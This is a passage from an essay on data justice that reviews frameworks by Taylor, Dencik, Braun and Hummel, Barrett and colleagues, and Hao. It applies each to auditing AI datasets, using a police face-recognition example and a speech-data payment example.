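- It should be inclusive.
- People should be able to contest decisions and hold those in charge to account.
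- It should show global responsibility.

The team presents these as a new version of Taylor's 2017 framework and first set them out in the 2022 study by Lopez Solano and colleagues, which the European Parliament requested. Both works apply the standards to arrangements such as data cooperatives, public data trusts (where a public body manages data for the public's benefit) and data collaboratives (partnerships between companies and public institutions). According to the 2022 study, none of these arrangements is good in itself. Large technology companies have used the idea of data trusts to gain control over data's public value, and in collaboratives the companies can dominate the supposedly independent body.

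An auditor who followed this approach would examine whoever holds the dataset. For the face dataset, the question about contesting decisions would be whether a teacher stopped at a station can take a challenge to the match and the list to someone with the authority to switch off the cameras. That would catch the injustice, but only after the cameras were running. The 2022 study suggests sharing oversight with local associations and municipalities, because harms from AI are often small and become visible only as complaints build up. An auditor could therefore collect complaints from these groups every few months instead of issuing one verdict.

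An institution can have good procedures and a terrible dataset, so the benchmarks would need to be used alongside the four criteria. The benchmarks are also broad, so one auditor may see a shared face database as a public good while another sees it as a danger.

A complaints procedure can also exist only on paper. Taylor and colleagues, quoted in Hintz's *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* (2025), call contestability "a question of power, not design". Hintz wants more attention to how citizens take part in practice. UK research by the Data Justice Lab, co-written by Hintz, found that people without expertise could discuss AI in depth on citizens' juries, small groups that hear evidence and make recommendations. Some juries influenced policy, but most gave participants no power to decide, and organisers could frame the discussion so that it led towards accepting a use of data.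 An auditor who finds that a jury approved a dataset should check who wrote the jury's question and whether a rejection would have had any effect.

### Collective action

Lina Dencik, a co-founder of the field, doubts that standards of this kind can do much by themselves. In *What role can governance play in data justice?* (2025), she argues that powerful interests are now openly pushing for unrestricted AI development, so benchmarks will matter only if they connect to political mobilisation. Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) reply in *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*, where they consider whether this political contest has made data governance obsolete.

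*'Rescuing' data justice?* (Dencik, 2025) applies more directly to dataset audits. Dencik argues that governments, companies and many campaigners in Europe have turned data justice into individual rights and market solutions. Companies trace harm to errors or bias in a dataset, so the natural remedy is to collect more data. An audit can easily follow this pattern. If it finds too few faces from a minority, the obvious recommendation is to photograph more people from that minority, and in the example that recommendation helped the police.

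Dencik borrows the idea of rescue from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wanted to free justice from a narrow concern with public institutions and apply it to how people treat one another throughout society. Dencik takes from Marxist writers the view that justice is mainly a criticism of existing power, and from feminist writers the aim of empowering people collectively. Dencik also draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data production affects whole populations, so protecting each individual's data is not enough, as the case of the 198,000 people outside the face dataset illustrates.

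Most of the practical evidence comes from workplaces. Research that Dencik cites suggests that employees with works councils (elected bodies with a legal say in management decisions) or similar rights are much better equipped to deal with data-driven management. Dencik also describes "algorithmic ecology", a method from a Los Angeles group that campaigns against police surveillance. Organisers map the ideas, institutions, daily operations and communities around an algorithm, aiming to dismantle whatever causes the harm.

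An auditor who took this seriously would start with the people at the railway stations and work backwards to the data. They would map the language ban, the ministry, the supplier and the bank, with the dataset as one small part. They would give the findings to a body that can act on them, such as a union or a residents' association, and accept that the main recommendation might have nothing to do with data.

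Algorithmic ecology has a weakness as an audit, because people who set out to dismantle a system are unlikely to find that system acceptable. It works better as a way to decide what to examine. Dencik's criticism of rights also has limits, which the article partly acknowledges. Dutch campaign groups stopped SyRI, a data-driven system used in welfare, by persuading a court that it violated existing human rights law.

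### Solidarity after the audit

Braun and Hummel (2022) argue in *Data justice and data solidarity* that guidelines on AI ethics often treat justice as if it meant only fairness. Distributions and procedures can be fair and still oppress people, so even a complete set of criteria might change nothing. If the ministry put cameras in every region and gave everyone the same right of appeal, the system would be more equal, but the teachers would still be on the list.

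They also claim that justice needs data solidarity, "the commitment to remedy data-facilitated experiences of injustice". People overlooked in data cannot always make themselves heard, so others have to take up their claims. Criteria for making people visible don't by themselves ensure that anyone will.

For an auditor, this mostly means staying involved after publication. The report could name who has promised to fix each failure and by when, and list the failures nobody was willing to take on. The auditor could then return after a year to see what happened. Heeks and Shekhar's mapping study would have benefited from such a step.

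Solidarity is an attitude, so an audit cannot require it or measure it directly. Checking whether a company kept its promises is a reasonable substitute, although the company may have kept them only to avoid bad publicity. Braun and Hummel also leave open what to do when one group's interests conflict with another's, as with the village council and the woman who wanted the dictation app.

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, some people applied a double standard by calling for mobile phone data to be shared more quickly than they would have in rich countries, where privacy tends to come first. An auditor could ask a dataset's makers whether they would accept the same terms for data about their own families.

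### African data ethics

Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025), in *African Data Ethics*, build a framework from 47 documents on philosophy, ethics and technology in Sub-Saharan Africa. It has seven major principles:

1. Decolonise, and challenge internal power asymmetry
2. Centre all communities
3. Uphold universal good
4. Practise communalism
5. Support data self-determination
6. Invest in data institutions and infrastructure
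7. Prioritise education and young people

Power comes first on this list, and it includes the power of African governments as well as foreign companies. Barrett and colleagues mention internet shutdowns, compulsory digital identity systems, and surveillance technology that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Considering government power helps avoid a mistake in simpler accounts of data colonialism, which can make local control look like a solution. In the face example, the threat came from the minority's own government.

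Barrett and colleagues' closest real case is BACE, a women-led facial recognition company that collected a diverse set of faces from its local community so that its software would work better for Black users. BACE first helped investigate financial fraud in Ghana, then expanded to identity checks for public and private organisations. Barrett and colleagues credit it with protecting privacy and performing well across groups, but they ask whether it ever found out if people were worried about surveillance, and they want the community involved after the photographs are taken. They report no harm from BACE's software, but a single audit would miss a change like the one from fraud investigation to identity checks.

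An auditor using this framework would check for continuing contact with the community and would consider people outside the dataset, because solidarity extends to every community that a technology could affect. The auditor would also treat disagreement differently. The philosophical sources describe elders who talk until everyone can accept a decision instead of taking a majority vote, and Barrett and colleagues want projects to record dissenting opinions. Such a record would include the objections of three coastal annotators who thought a nickname was insulting. But reaching consensus takes time, and a powerful elder may find it easier to hold out than a young woman would.

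The evidence for the framework is uneven. One author chose and coded most of the documents, and the team calls the result an introduction, not a complete account. The team compared six other ethical frameworks with its own 23 detailed principles and found that none covered more than 65% of them, but any framework would look incomplete when measured against someone else's list. The team also judges that Masakhane, the language research network, follows every principle. That judgment relies on documents about the network and the network's own public statements, and an auditor would also want to interview former members.

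### Calling poorer countries "data rich"

Governments and companies sometimes describe poorer countries as "data rich", meaning that their people's languages, faces and habits are a resource for AI. In *Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), an interview published before an AI summit in India, the journalist Karen Hao argues that this flattering phrase invites extraction. A country that lacks capital offers its data, minerals and cheap labour in exchange for a place in the AI industry, much as colonies once supplied raw materials. Hao sympathises with governments in this position, since colonial rule is one reason they have little else to offer.

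Hao cites the leaders of Te Hiku Media, who compare data to land that colonisers took and then tried to sell back. The leaders say companies now want to take Māori data and "sell it back to us as a service". *Data Justice Policy Brief* (2025) also recommends guarding against the extraction and concentration of data, through economic regulation as well as rights.

An auditor could compare what a company pays people for their data with what it charges their country for the resulting tool. Suppose a foreign company pays villagers $20 an hour for 5,000 hours of speech, or $100,000 in total, and then charges the country's health service $15,000 a month for a transcription tool. After seven months the health service has paid more than the villagers received. That doesn't prove exploitation, because the tool may save far more than it costs. It matters more whether the health service could change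 supplier or get the recordings to build its own tool. The auditor should also check whether the funding documents describe the villagers as partners or as an untapped supply of data.

Hao goes further, arguing that countries should reject the race to build large general-purpose models in favour of small, specialised ones that communities control. The interview gives examples, including Te Hiku's speech recognition, but doesn't compare costs or results. In some languages, large commercial models now do very well on tests of everyday knowledge, and a community might reasonably prefer renting a good tool to owning a poor one. The case for building locally is much stronger in a language such as Ekpeye, which even the best models handle badly.
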